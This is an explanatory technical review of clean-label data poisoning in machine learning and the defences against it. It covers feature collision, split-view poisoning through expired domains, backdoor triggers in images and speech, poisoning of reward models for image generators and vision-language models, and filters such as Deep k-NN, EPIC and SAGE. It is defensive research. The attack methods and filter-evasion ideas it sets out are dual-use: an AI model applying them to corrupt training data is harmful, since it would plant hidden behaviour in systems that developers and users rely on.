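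Having more weights than training pictures is not enough to produce the 100% success rate that Shafahi and colleagues attribute to it. In the test with different dataset sizes, the last layer also had more weights than pictures when there were 512 features and 500 pictures, yet feature collision succeeded only about 2% of the time.

The layer very probably fitted the poisons in that test, since it could fit 99.98% of clean pictures even when there were 2,500 of them. If so, the distance condition for a successful attack suggests that the collisions were incomplete. Measuring the feature distances in failed attacks would test this inference.

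Bullseye polytope's results support this inference. In *SAGE*, it had success rates of 95–100%, compared with 15–35% for feature collision under the same pixel limits, so poisons could work in that setting. Unlike feature collision, bullseye polytope can work even when no single poison gets close to the target.

The reason the collisions would be incomplete is less certain. Small pictures give the attacker fewer pixels to alter, but that doesn't easily explain the result at the loosest limit. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 22/255 gives a total change of length 4.78, more than the 4.06 available in the dog-and-fish test at 2/255. Feature collision still succeeded only 35% of the time. Total length is a rough guide, however, because extractors differ in how strongly they respond to a change of the same size.

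Augmentation may also contribute, because the attacker computes a collision for one exact picture, and a cropped or mirrored copy can have different features. Augmentation during pretraining could also make the extractor harder to manipulate. The drop from 92% to 42% in the rebuilt fine-tuning experiment suggests that augmentation matters, but that experiment did not use a frozen extractor. A direct test would repeat the dog-and-fish attack and introduce the benchmark's conditions one at a time.

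## Where the same method threatens current systems

To use feature collision against a real system, an attacker must get pictures into its training data and know or guess its feature extractor. Many systems meet only one of these conditions. Outsiders can add pictures to the largest image collections, but developers mostly use those collections to train new extractors from scratch, where collisions almost always fail. The attack works better on the frozen extractors that developers reuse with smaller collections of their own.

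### Ways into the training data

A collection of billions of pictures is too large and legally risky to distribute, so its publisher usually releases a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures. Anyone who controls an address when a user downloads from it can serve a different picture from the one the publisher saw. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this split-view poisoning. The simplest way to gain control is to buy an expired domain name.

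"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" reports expired domains in all ten datasets it examined. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought enough of them to control at least 0.01% of each dataset for no more than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,800 of the roughly 408 million captioned pictures listed. Even a new dataset is exposed, because some domains expire during the months it takes to compile the list. On the day COYO-700M came out, 0.1% of its pictures were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for under $1,000.

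To find out whether people still download these lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests without serving any pictures. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

The buyer of a domain controls the picture but not its caption, much as in the clean-label threat model. An attacker would therefore look for URLs whose captions already name the base class. Carlini and colleagues simulated this by replacing 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total. They trained a model to match pictures with captions, and it misclassified the chosen picture in 60% of attempts.

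This result is little evidence about feature collision. According to the same paper, attacks on data that nobody inspects don't need to be stealthy. The attacker can serve the target image itself under a caption that names the base class, which is simpler than feature collision and doesn't depend on a feature extractor.

The publishers of six of the ten datasets have since closed this route by adding SHA-256 hashes, digital fingerprints that change if a file changes at all, and the most popular download tool gained an option to check them. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes. Older face datasets already had them, but most of the download scripts didn't check them.

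Checking hashes also shrinks the dataset. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Most of the rest had probably changed for harmless reasons such as resizing, but a strict check would discard them all. The check also misses any poison that was already online when the publisher made the list.

Automatic data selection gives attackers another opening. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes how developers build huge collections without manual labelling. LAION's filter uses CLIP, a public network that represents pictures and text in the same feature space, to keep only pictures that match their captions. The developers of DINOv2, another public network, started with trusted pictures and searched 1.2 billion web pictures for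 similar ones, producing a collection of 142 million.

These filters could block a feature collision or help it succeed. A poison that looks like a fish but has a dog's features in CLIP should match the caption "fish" poorly, so LAION's filter might remove it. In the DINOv2 process, an attacker might use a collision to get an unrelated picture selected by giving it features close to those of a trusted one. Both possibilities follow from how the filters work but would need testing.

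Language models have a similar weakness. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied public comment sections and found comments on 3.4% of the web pages they sampled. In simulations, 71.9% of injected comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those survived filtering. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the training data would have to try about 190,000 pages. The study covers only text, but it shows that an attacker who can post something online may still fail to get it into a training set.

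### Why public extractors help the attacker

Training a good feature extractor for images, usually called an encoder in recent work, takes a lot of data and computing power. Many developers therefore reuse public encoders such as CLIP and BLIP, which were trained on captioned images. If the developer keeps the encoder frozen, the attacker can download the same weights and avoid the mismatch between networks that made many black-box attacks fail.

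An attacker who knows the encoder has an advantage, but developers can remove it by fine-tuning the encoder or using an unpublished one. Even against a known encoder, plain feature collision often fails.

### Hidden triggers in pictures and speech

The original attack works on one target image, which the attacker must have in advance. Saha and colleagues removed this requirement by turning the collision into a backdoor. They altered pictures of the base class until their features matched those of pictures from another class with a small patch pasted on. The patch never appears in the training data. After the victim trains on the poisons, the attacker can get a new picture from the other class misclassified by pasting the patch onto it.

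To make the patch work on unseen pictures and in any position, the attacker draws new pictures at each step, pastes the patch on them in random places, and pairs each poison with the closest patched picture in feature space, which the poison must then match. In the experiments, 100 poisons were added to 800 clean pictures of the base class. In one, a patch covering less than 2% of the picture cut the classifier's accuracy from 98% to 40%. This attack is more general than the original, but the attacker must now be able to alter the test image. *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2022) applies the method to a newer type of network.

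Feature collision also works on sound. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) used it in *DRL-CLBA* to attack programs that recognise spoken commands, speakers or emotions. They hid a trigger sound in recordings from one class, then altered recordings from the base class until a network gave both nearly the same features. For example, an altered recording of "left" might have nearly the same features as a recording of "no" with the trigger hidden in it.

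With 0.8% of the training data poisoned, the attack's average success rate was between 88% and 90% on three collections of spoken commands. It was lower for emotion recognition, at 77% on Chinese recordings and 83% on English ones, according to the paper's table. Poisons made on one network succeeded 77% to 84% of the time on a ResNet-50 the attacker had not used. Targeted poisons for images have transferred between networks much less well.

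These rates aren't directly comparable with those for images, because the attacker also alters the test recording. The percentage budget may be misleading here too. One of the datasets has 35 commands, so if the classes are about equal in size and 0.8% refers to the whole training set, the attacker altered more than a quarter of the base class.

### Teaching an image generator the wrong preferences

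BadReward, the attack in *The Alignment Illusion*, relies on both a frozen public encoder and data from outsiders. It targets programs that generate pictures from written prompts. Developers often finish training such a program by showing people two pictures for the same prompt and asking which is better. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the generator then learns to produce pictures that the reward model scores highly. Many reward models consist of a frozen encoder such as CLIP or BLIP with a few new layers on top, much like the dog-and-fish classifier.

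Suppose the attacker wants the generator to draw strawberries whenever a prompt mentions fruit. They prepare three pictures:

- a good picture of fruit without strawberries, which serves as the base image
- a picture with strawberries, which serves as the target image
- a poor picture of fruit without strawberries

They alter the good picture until its features match those of the strawberry picture, then submit it for comparison with the poor one. Annotators see a good picture next to a bad one and naturally choose the good one. Training then makes the following loss smaller:

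loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward model's score. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.13 when the chosen picture's score is higher by 2. Training therefore raises the score of the altered picture. The score depends on the encoder's features, and the altered picture has nearly the same features as real pictures of strawberries, so their scores rise too.

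In the experiments, poisoned pairs made up 2% of the comparisons, and each pixel value could change by up to 8 out of 255. A looser limit brought no further gain, because the gap between the features had already stopped shrinking. A reward model built on CLIP scored the picture with strawberries higher in 55.5% of test pairs before poisoning and in all of them afterwards.

The researchers then trained two generators, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, in two ways. GRPO uses the reward model and reinforces whichever of the generator's own pictures score best. DPO trains the generator on the comparisons directly, so the attacker has to match features in the generator's own image encoder instead. The table gives the percentage of generated pictures that contained the attacker's concept, as judged by a majority of three AI models:

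| Phrase in the prompt → concept | SDXL, clean | SDXL, DPO | SDXL, GRPO | SD 3.5, clean | SD 3.5, DPO | SD 3.5, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accident → blood | 3 | 52 | 61 | 5 | 41 | 93 |
| Attractive lady → black skin | 2 | 88 | 52 | 2 | 88 | 68 |
| CEO → bald | 5 | 54 | 63 | 9 | 92 | 65 |
| Fruit → strawberry | 9 | 79 | 86 | 6 | 97 | 90 |
| Cat → anime style | 4 | 83 | 53 | 0 | 16 | 2 |
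| Old → eyeglasses | 27 | 97 | 84 | 8 | 92 | 88 |

The attack affects any prompt that contains the chosen phrase, which is a much broader effect than misclassifying one image. Ordinary users trigger it without the attacker's involvement. On general prompts, standard scores for how appealing images are and how well they match the prompt changed by at most 0.6%, so a routine quality check would probably miss the attack.

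The attack failed only when the attacker wanted Stable Diffusion 3.5 to draw cats in anime style. The clean generator had produced no such pictures in 256 attempts, and GRPO can reinforce only what the generator already draws. This explanation for the failure is plausible but was not tested separately.

They also argue that GRPO amplifies a small bias by repeatedly rewarding it, but the results don't suggest that this makes the attack stronger overall. Averaged over the 12 combinations of goal and generator, the concept appeared in 73% of pictures with DPO, which has no such repeated reward, and in 67% with GRPO.

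The altered pictures have an SSIM of about 0.90. Their PSNR is above 35 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about four brightness levels out of 255.

In the annotation study described earlier, the altered picture won more than nine comparisons in ten. A picture that openly showed the concept won only 70.83%, so the disguise also helped to win the comparison. The reported flagging rate of 0.83% probably comes from a majority vote, because one of the three annotators flagged 7.5% on their own. A company that acts on a single annotator's warning could therefore catch more poisons than the 0.83% rate suggests.

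The attack is difficult because the attacker must get pairs of pictures into the company's annotation process and know the encoder. The researchers assume this access to the annotation process and do not demonstrate it. Current developers use both public and unpublished encoders. Some have also replaced human annotators with AI judges, and the study did not test whether such a judge would prefer the altered picture. An AI judge with a similar encoder might respond to the hidden strawberries instead of the visible fruit.

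### Vision-language models and protective uses

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures, and many of them use encoders similar to CLIP. *Shadowcast* (2024) describes poisoned picture-text pairs for these models, where each picture appears to a person to match its text. The attacker can make the model misidentify something, as in the original attack, or influence the longer answers it writes about a picture.

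Artists and photo owners can use related methods to defend themselves. Nightshade, a tool from the University of Chicago, lets artists alter their work before posting it so that it harms generators trained on it without permission. For example, it can give a picture of a dog the features of a cat while leaving the caption "dog" correct. *The Alignment Illusion* uses Nightshade for comparison and reports that the tool made generators produce the intended concept in 44% to 94% of pictures. The effect might not last, because in a separate test, later training on clean human preferences steadily weakened poisoning added to a generator during fine-tuning.

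Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *DP²-VL*, designed a similar defence for personal photos. It is meant to stop someone from fine-tuning a vision-language model on a person's social media photos so that it recognises them and reveals their name, belongings or relationships. The method changes each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255 to push the photo's features, z, towards their exact opposite, −z, rather than towards the features of another picture. A model fine-tuned on the altered photos then learns to link the person's name with features that their ordinary photos don't have.

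The fine-tuned model identified people in 94% of tests when their photos were unprotected and in 2% when every photo was protected. When a fifth of the photos were unprotected, it succeeded in 51% of tests. This is a serious limitation because people can't alter old photos that others have already copied or new ones that friends post. The person collecting the photos can also weaken the protection by removing some of the alteration. The model identified people in 24% of tests after strong JPEG compression and in 28% after cleaning with an image generator.

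Miao and colleagues computed the protection separately for each model they tested. A photo owner, like an attacker, therefore has to know or guess which encoder someone else will use.

### Confirmed cases

None of these studies reports a confirmed case of feature collision against a system in use. In the slides for the talk *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, Carlini (2023) wrote that there were about 6,000 papers on adversarial machine learning and "almost no 'real' attacks".

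Carlini and colleagues looked for real cases of split-view poisoning by searching for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found one such domain in a dataset of 3.3 million pictures, but its new owner was only showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M. Their search could not have detected poisons that were online before the publisher compiled the list, or poisons that reached a company through uploads or annotation work.

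Real incidents with other kinds of backdoor may have occurred. Huang, Yao and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the security company 360 that a backdoored model on the Hugging Chat Assistants service leaked information when users entered email-related text. That case involved replacing the model rather than poisoning its training data.

The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried feature collision. A successful attack leaves overall accuracy almost unchanged, and the victim may mistake the one wrong answer for an ordinary error. But attackers often have easier options. They can use mislabelled pictures if nobody checks the training data, or alter the test image directly if they control it.

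## Finding the poisons and training so that they fail

After a successful feature collision, the poison has the label "fish" but lies among the dogs in feature space. A defender can therefore compute the features of the training images, look for images whose labels differ from those of their neighbors, and delete them before training. The defender can also train in a way that weakens the poisons, or split the data so that each poison affects only a small part of the outcome.

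### A vote among neighbours

Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, proposed the most direct check. For each training image, the defender finds the k other images nearest to it in feature space and deletes the image if its label differs from the most common label among them.

Suppose three poisons labelled "fish" lie close together around the target, with many real dogs slightly further out. The outcome depends on k:

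| k | Neighbours of a poison | Poison | Neighbours of a real dog beside the poisons | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 fish, 1 dog | Stays | 3 fish | Goes |
| 5 | 2 fish, 3 dogs | Goes | 3 fish, 2 dogs | Goes |
| 7 | 2 fish, 5 dogs | Goes | 3 fish, 4 dogs | Stays |

Only the largest k gets both images right. If k is more than twice the number of poisons, the poisons can't form a majority in any neighbourhood. Their label could still be the most common if the other neighbours belonged to several classes, but Peri and colleagues did not see this happen.

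The defender doesn't know how many poisons there are, so the recommended k is between one and two times the number of images in a class. With a much larger k, the vote includes images from neighbouring classes and the filter deletes too many clean images. If the true class is small, it may have too few images to outvote the poisons. The defence became less reliable when the true class had less than 70% as many images as the others, but copying its images until all the classes were the same size fixed this.

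Peri and colleagues tested the filter only on attacks that had succeeded without it. Against 16 fine-tuning attacks with 50 overlaid poisons each, it found 799 of the 800 poisons, deleted 0.6% of the clean images and stopped every attack. Against convex polytope attacks, it found all 510 poisons and deleted 4.3% of the clean images. As a control, they deleted a tenth of the images at random, which stopped a third of the convex polytope attacks. A defence that stops a third of the attacks in such a test may therefore be no better than random deletion.

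In both tests, the features came from a network whose initial training used only clean data. A victim who trains from scratch on suspect data has no such network.

### Distance from the centre of the class

An older filter averages the features of each class to find its centre, then deletes a fixed share of the class, starting with the images furthest from the centre. These images should include poisons whose features have moved towards another class.

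The poisons also shift the centre towards themselves. Suppose the clean images of the base class all lie at one point, the poisons lie a distance d away, and the poisons make up a share q of the class. The centre is then qd from the clean images and (1 − q)d from the poisons. If q is 0.1, the poisons are nine times as far from the centre as the clean images, but if q is 0.5, both are equally far away and the filter can't separate them.

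The defender must also delete at least a share q of every class, because they don't know which one is the base class. With ten equal classes, poisons that make up 1% of the training data make up 10% of their class, so the filter has to discard a tenth of all the data to remove them.

Aghakhani and colleagues tested both filters against bullseye polytope, using a frozen extractor and 500 training images:

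| Filter | Poisons | Images deleted | Poisons among them | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | – | – | 42.5% |
| Deep k-NN, k = 1 | 5 | 36.5 | 3.2 | 20.5% |
| Deep k-NN, k = 10 | 5 | 26.4 | 5.0 | 0% |
| Centre distance, 10% | 5 | 50 | 5.0 | 0.25% |
| None | 10 | – | – | 57.75% |
| Deep k-NN, k = 10 | 10 | 28.3 | 6.5 | 26.5% |
| Deep k-NN, k = 22 | 10 | 31.2 | 9.9 | 0.25% |
| Centre distance, 10% | 10 | 50 | 5.0 | 37.5% |
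| Centre distance, 20% | 10 | 100 | 9.9 | 0.25% |

To remove poisons that made up 1% of the data, Deep k-NN discarded about 5% of it and the centre filter 10%. Doubling the number of poisons doubled the number of clean images that the centre filter discarded, while Deep k-NN discarded about 21 clean images either way. The extractor probably places those images in the wrong class even without an attack.

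When 25 of the 50 ships in the training set were poisons, the centre filter failed almost completely. Deleting 40% of the data lowered the attack's success rate only from 75% to 70%.

### When the vote fails

Deep k-NN also fails when the poisons outnumber the images of the true class. Aghakhani and colleagues found that most poisons then pass the vote because their neighbours are mainly other poisons.

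A target that belongs to none of the victim's classes causes a similar problem. For example, an attacker might want a face recognition system to accept a stranger who has no photos in the training set. No group of correctly labelled photos surrounds the stranger in feature space, so nothing outvotes the poisons there. Aghakhani and colleagues simulated this by using photos of flowers as targets for a classifier that had no flower class. With k = 50, which fully stopped the attack on ordinary targets, the attack still succeeded 66% of the time. Stopping it completely required a k above 150, which also removed 45 clean images.

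Deep k-NN's results also vary between studies. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021), bullseye polytope succeeded in 75% of attempts against deep k-NN, with 500 poisons and a pixel limit of 16/255. *SAGE* reports 0% with the same number of poisons and pixel limit. The choice of k could explain part of the gap, since 500 poisons require a k above 1,000. Bullseye polytope is also harder to catch by voting than a plain collision, because only the average of its poisons has to match the target, so individual poisons can stay among images of their own class.

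### EPIC: deleting isolated images during training

EPIC, from Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, needs neither a clean network nor any knowledge of the attack. It compares images by their gradients during training. After a warm-up of several epochs, the defender repeats these steps:

1. In each class, choose a set of representative images, 10% to 30% of the data, so that every image has a representative with a similar gradient.
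2. Attach each image to its nearest representative.
3. Delete every representative that has no other image attached to it.
4. Train on the remaining images for a few epochs, then start again.

The method is based on Yang and colleagues' observation of which poisons matter. They looked for the smallest group that could make an attack succeed without the others. For gradient matching against training from scratch, 8% of the 500 poisons were enough, while bullseye polytope on a frozen extractor needed about 90% of its poisons. They found that these effective poisons move away from their own class in gradient space, each along its own path from its base image to the target, and so become isolated early in training.

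In the EPIC paper's tests on frozen extractors, the defense lowered the success rate of bullseye polytope from 86% to 1% and that of feature collision from 40% to 0%, with no loss of accuracy. When models were trained from scratch, the version of EPIC with 10% representatives cut the success rate of gradient matching from 45% to 2.3%, but accuracy fell from 94.95% to 92.50% and training took 110 minutes instead of 78.

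To get past EPIC, an attacker needs effective poisons whose gradients form a cluster. Perfect feature collisions would have identical last-layer gradients, so they would cluster together and EPIC would not remove them. EPIC still finds most feature-collision poisons, which is further evidence that the collisions in these tests were incomplete.

### Meta-Sift: choosing images to trust

Meta-Sift, the defence that Zeng and colleagues proposed alongside their study of human inspectors, is designed only to pick out a small set of images that contains no poisons, not to find every poison.

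Many other defences need a set of clean images for comparison, and a single poisoned image in that set can make them fail. One detector caught 99.95% of poisoned images when it learned from 100 clean images, but only 3.11% when one of the 100 was poisoned.

Meta-Sift looks for a split of the data where a network trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. A network trained only on clean images should make a large error on an image with a dog's features and the label "fish", so poisons should end up in the second part. There are too many splits to try them all, so Meta-Sift gives each image a weight between 0 and 1, which a small second network adjusts during training. Meta-Sift repeats this with several networks and with randomly cropped, rotated and blurred copies of the images, averages the weights, and keeps the images with the highest average weight in each class.

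On CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues used it to select 1,000 images under each of 12 attacks, and no selection contained a poison. One of the attacks was the original feature collision, with poisons making up 10% of the base class. Simpler rankings did much worse, and ranking images by their pixel distance from the class average was no better than choosing at random.

The selection becomes less reliable as it grows. On a traffic-sign dataset, under a backdoor attack that altered only the images, it stayed highly accurate up to about 2,000 images, or 5% of the data. That many images are enough to support another defence but not to train a good classifier.

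### SAGE: learning from poisons already found

*SAGE*, by Han, Atefi and colleagues, uses both verified clean images and known poisons. The standard set-up for CIFAR-10 has two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisons, 22 images in total.

So few examples can't train a detector, so the method has no detector to train. The defender first trains a feature extractor on a separate collection, CIFAR-100, in a way that places images of the same class close together. The extractor then stays fixed. For each suspect image x, the defender measures the similarity between its features and those of the 22 verified images, and computes

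score(x) = Σ over verified poisons of exp(τ · sim) / Σ over all verified images of exp(τ · sim)

Here sim is the cosine of the angle between two lists of features, and τ sets how much the closest matches dominate. The defender deletes the image if the score is at least 0.5.

With τ = 13, about the value the paper gives for this extractor, an image with a similarity of 0.9 to both poisons and 0.6 to all 20 clean images scores 0.83, so the defender deletes it. If its similarity to the poisons is 0.7, it scores 0.27 and stays. Because clean images outnumber poisons ten to one, the defender deletes an image only if its similarity to the poisons exceeds its similarity to the clean images by about 0.18. Another table in the same paper gives τ as 3.53 for what appears to be the same extractor, which would raise that margin to 0.65. Anyone rebuilding the method would have to determine which value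 is right.

*SAGE* compares several defences on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with 500 poisons, over 20 trials. These results are for a pixel limit of 8/255:

| Defence | Feature collision succeeds | Bullseye polytope succeeds | Bullseye poisons found | Images deleted (bullseye) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 100% | – | – |
| Deep k-NN | 0% | 20% | 65 | 252 |
| Meta-Sift, reversed | 15% | 25% | 70 | 1,000 |
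| EPIC | 0% | 10% | 448 | 9,243 |
| SAGE | 0% | 0% | 500 | 847 |

Meta-Sift is at a disadvantage here, because the researchers reversed its purpose by deleting the 1,000 images it ranked lowest.

SAGE also held both feature-space attacks to 0% at the looser limits of 16/255 and 22/255, and gradient matching to at most 5%. In every setting, it found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisons and deleted 1.5% to 2.0% of the training data. Between a third and a half of the deleted images were clean.

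EPIC discarded far more images. It deleted at least about 9,200 when the extractor was pretrained, and 19,000 to 20,000 when the victim trained from scratch. There it caught only about 58 of the 500 poisons, while deleting the same number of images at random would have caught about 200. The attack still mostly failed. This is compatible with the claim by Yang and colleagues that only about 8% of such poisons, or 40 out of 500, make the attack succeed, but nobody checked whether EPIC had deleted those 40.

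The zeros in the table are less certain than they look, because no successes in 20 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. Feature collision succeeded only three times without a defence, so a defence had few successes to prevent.

In the from-scratch tests, undefended networks classified about 95% of clean pictures correctly, while those trained after Deep k-NN filtering reached only about 90%. Deep k-NN had deleted just 205 to 242 of 50,000 images, too few to plausibly lower accuracy by five percentage points. The defended networks probably trained under different conditions, which may also have lowered the attack's success rate. That would explain how Deep k-NN seemed to cut gradient matching's success rate from 75% to 10% while finding only 19 of its 500 poisons.

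### What SAGE depends on

SAGE did less well on TinyImageNet, where it found 126 of 250 poisons and deleted 187 images in total. The success rate of bullseye polytope fell from 30% (six of 20 trials) to 10% (two of 20), a difference that could be chance. Accuracy did not fall. The work of checking also grows with the number of classes, since two verified clean images per class would mean 400 images for a collection with 200 classes.

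Balance across the classes matters more than the number of verified images. When the researchers drew the clean examples at random instead of evenly from each class, the filter deleted 1,500 to 2,200 clean images, up from about 200. It also needed five known poisons, rather than two, to find most of the others.

It is unclear what the similarity scores detect. Collisions computed for one network usually fail in another, and SAGE uses its own extractor. SAGE also finds gradient-matching poisons, which don't need to collide with the target. The extractor may be responding to a texture that poisons from the same attack share, in which case a filter built on poisons from one attack might miss those from another.

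The main difficulty is finding the first two poisons. If 1% of the images are poisons, a perfect inspector would have to check about 200 random images to find two. In the study of human inspectors, the detection rate was about 14%. At that rate, an inspector would have to check about 1,400 images and would raise many false alarms. *SAGE* assumes a forensic expert who gets every verdict right, and does not test what happens if a poison is mistakenly included among the verified clean images.

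The assumption is most reasonable after an incident, when the defender knows which image the network got wrong and can examine training images with similar features. It helps little against an attack with very few poisons. The original dog-and-fish attack used one, so a defender who found it would already have solved the problem.

### Attackers who know about the filter

In nearly all these tests of filters, the attacker made the poisons without considering the defence. Geiping and colleagues point out that an attacker making poisons can try to minimise whatever a filter measures.

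An attacker can get past Deep k-NN by placing extra poisons beside the first ones to win the vote. Extra poisons can also weaken the centre filter by shifting the centre. To evade EPIC, an attacker could try to make poisons whose gradients stay similar throughout training. Yang and colleagues expect that this would take too much computation and might weaken the attack, but they leave open how to choose suitable base images.

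Without SAGE's extractor, an attacker can't compute the similarity scores, and even with it, the attacker doesn't know which images the expert will verify. A set of poisons that don't resemble one another is a more serious threat, because known poisons would then help little in finding the rest. Making the poisons this varied might make each one less effective. *SAGE* describes this attack but does not test it.

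### Training that tolerates poisons

A victim can also leave the poisons in and try to make the network less sensitive to them. Geiping and colleagues compared several ways of doing this against three filters. They used bullseye polytope to attack a frozen ResNet-18, with 500 poisons and a perturbation limit of 16/255. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Accuracy | Minutes |
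|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92.0% | 8 |
| Random noise | 90% | 90.5% | 9 |
| Differentially private training, most noise | 85% | 69.8% | 8 |
| Ordinary adversarial training, ε = 8 | 5% | 77.8% | 42 |
| Adversarial training against poisons, half of each batch | 70% | 89.8% | 35 |
| Adversarial training against poisons, three quarters | 10% | 88.6% | 40 |
| Deep k-NN | 75% | 91.9% | 209 |
| Activation clustering | 0% | 91.3% | 7 |
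| Spectral signatures | 0% | 92.1% | 9 |

**Added noise.** Random noise hardly helped, probably because its effects on the features mostly cancel out. Differentially private training limits how far any one image can move the weights and adds noise to each update, so it should work best against a single poison. Here 500 poisons pushed the weights in the same direction, and the attack still succeeded in 85% of attempts even when the defense had lowered accuracy by 22 points. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the method held gradient matching to a 2% success rate against models trained from scratch, but accuracy fell from 95% to 81%.

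In **ordinary adversarial training**, the victim alters each training image to make the network as wrong as possible, then trains on the altered version with the correct label. The network learns to ignore faint pixel patterns, including those that make collisions possible. Peri and colleagues found that this stopped 98.6% of convex polytope attacks but lowered accuracy from about 94% to 85%.

Geiping and colleagues use adversarial training to defend against poisons. They randomly split each batch into mock targets and mock base images, and choose a wrong label for the targets. They then run five steps of their own gradient-matching attack to turn the base images into poisons. The network trains on both groups with their correct labels, so it learns to classify the targets correctly despite the poisons.

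This defence reduced the success rate of the original feature collision attack from 100% to 15% when the practice poisons were themselves collisions, and to 0% when they were made by gradient matching. The attackers in these tests knew the defended network and computed their poisons on it, which is a much harder test than most filters have faced. Plots of the features suggest that the defence works because a poison with a dog's features is handled as a mislabelled dog, which the network does not fit, so the decision boundary stays where it was.

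The defence has to be strong to be useful. Bullseye polytope still succeeded 70% of the time when half of each batch served as practice poisons. Much of the protection lies in the feature extractor, so the publisher of a public network could do the computationally demanding training once. The attack succeeded 20% of the time against an extractor trained this way with a last layer trained normally on poisoned data.

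**Strong augmentation.** Mixup trains on blends of two images, and cutout covers a random patch of each image with grey. Geiping and colleagues show that both are simple forms of their own defence. Blending random pairs of images imitates the faint overlay in the fine-tuning attack, so mixup trains the network on images similar to those poisons. Their measured results are for a backdoor attack, where pasting patches from other training images onto each image cut the success rate from 80% to 26% and lowered accuracy by only half a point. These results are little evidence about collisions in a frozen extractor, because the victim's augmentation can't change the extractor.

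**Purifying the images.** A victim can also compress or redraw every picture before training to erase the attacker's pattern. The closest evidence comes from Miao and colleagues, who altered personal photos to protect privacy. Most of that protection survived both JPEG compression and cleaning with an image generator. Those alterations were not feature collisions with a target, so purification might work better or worse against feature-collision poisons.

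The two filters in the table that need the least compute did better than any change to training. Activation clustering divides each class into two groups by their features and deletes the smaller one. Spectral signatures delete the images that stand out most along the direction in which the class varies most. The test favored both filters, because the researchers set them to look for the exact number of poisons and because 500 heavily altered images near one point are easy to spot. Yang and colleagues found that these two filters still let about one in ten gradient matching attacks succeed when the model was trained from scratch.

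### Guarantees from splitting the data

All the defences so far are supported only by experiments, and a better attack could defeat them. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gives a guarantee that holds for any poisons, including ones nobody has invented yet.

The victim divides the training images into k separate parts and trains one network on each. The k networks then vote on the class of each new image. A fixed rule assigns each training image to a part using only the image itself, for instance the remainder when the sum of its pixel values is divided by k, so inserting a poison doesn't move any other image to a different part. The victim also fixes the order of the images and the random starting weights, so that a network changes only if its own part changes.

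One inserted poison can then affect only one network. In the worst case, it switches that network's vote from the leading class to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. Suppose 120 networks vote "dog" and 99 vote "fish", a lead of 21. Ten poisons can at most change the result to 110 against 109, and "dog" still wins. An eleventh could reverse it. In general, the prediction is safe from

ρ = ⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2⌋

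inserted images, where the brackets mean rounding down. The term t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. It makes no difference to a lead of 21, but it reduces the guarantee for a lead of 20 from ten poisons to nine.

Most published attacks replace training images with altered versions. Each replacement counts as two changes because it removes the original and inserts a new image, possibly in a different part. A lead of 21 is therefore safe from ten added poisons but only five replacements.

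On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the predictions for at least half of the test images against nine insertions or deletions in the training set. The number was 20 for traffic signs and more than 500 for handwritten digits. A guarantee against nine insertions covers the single poison in the dog-and-fish attack, but not the 500 poisons in the usual CIFAR-10 benchmark. The guarantee applies to each test image separately, so a company can check how many changes it covers for the images that most need protection.

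An earlier kind of guarantee covers small changes to existing images, which is closer to the clean-label setting, but it is far weaker. According to Levine and Feizi, the largest change it could certify on a set of 13,007 handwritten digits had a total length (L2 norm) of two pixels across the whole set. A single CIFAR-10 poison can come close to that total when each pixel value may change by up to 8/255.

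### The price of a guarantee

More parts allow a larger voting lead, but each network has fewer images to learn from. With 20 parts, every network would get 2,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. In the benchmark tests, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on that many reached only 60% accuracy. Voting recovers some of the lost accuracy, but even a unanimous vote of 20 networks can withstand at most ten inserted images. Protection against hundreds of poisons would therefore require parts too small to train on.

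*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports a similar drop in accuracy for networks that classify items by their links to one another. With 100 parts, accuracy on one collection fell to just over 20%. The paper's own method raised it to between 70% and 80%, but it protects against changes to labels and links, not altered pictures.

Later methods make better use of the same data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) splits the data into smaller parts and uses each part to train several networks. *Run-Off Election* (2023) adds a second round of voting, in which every network chooses between the two leading classes from the first round. Networks that first voted for other classes can therefore still affect the result. An attacker can change the prediction by flipping votes in the second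 round or by getting the class that would otherwise win eliminated in the first, so the guarantee has to cover both. When it was published, the method had the highest guaranteed accuracy against general poisoning.

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) obtains stronger guarantees while splitting the training data into notably few parts, by examining how each network responds to its training data. These guarantees cover only attackers who change labels, so they don't help against feature collision, which doesn't change labels.

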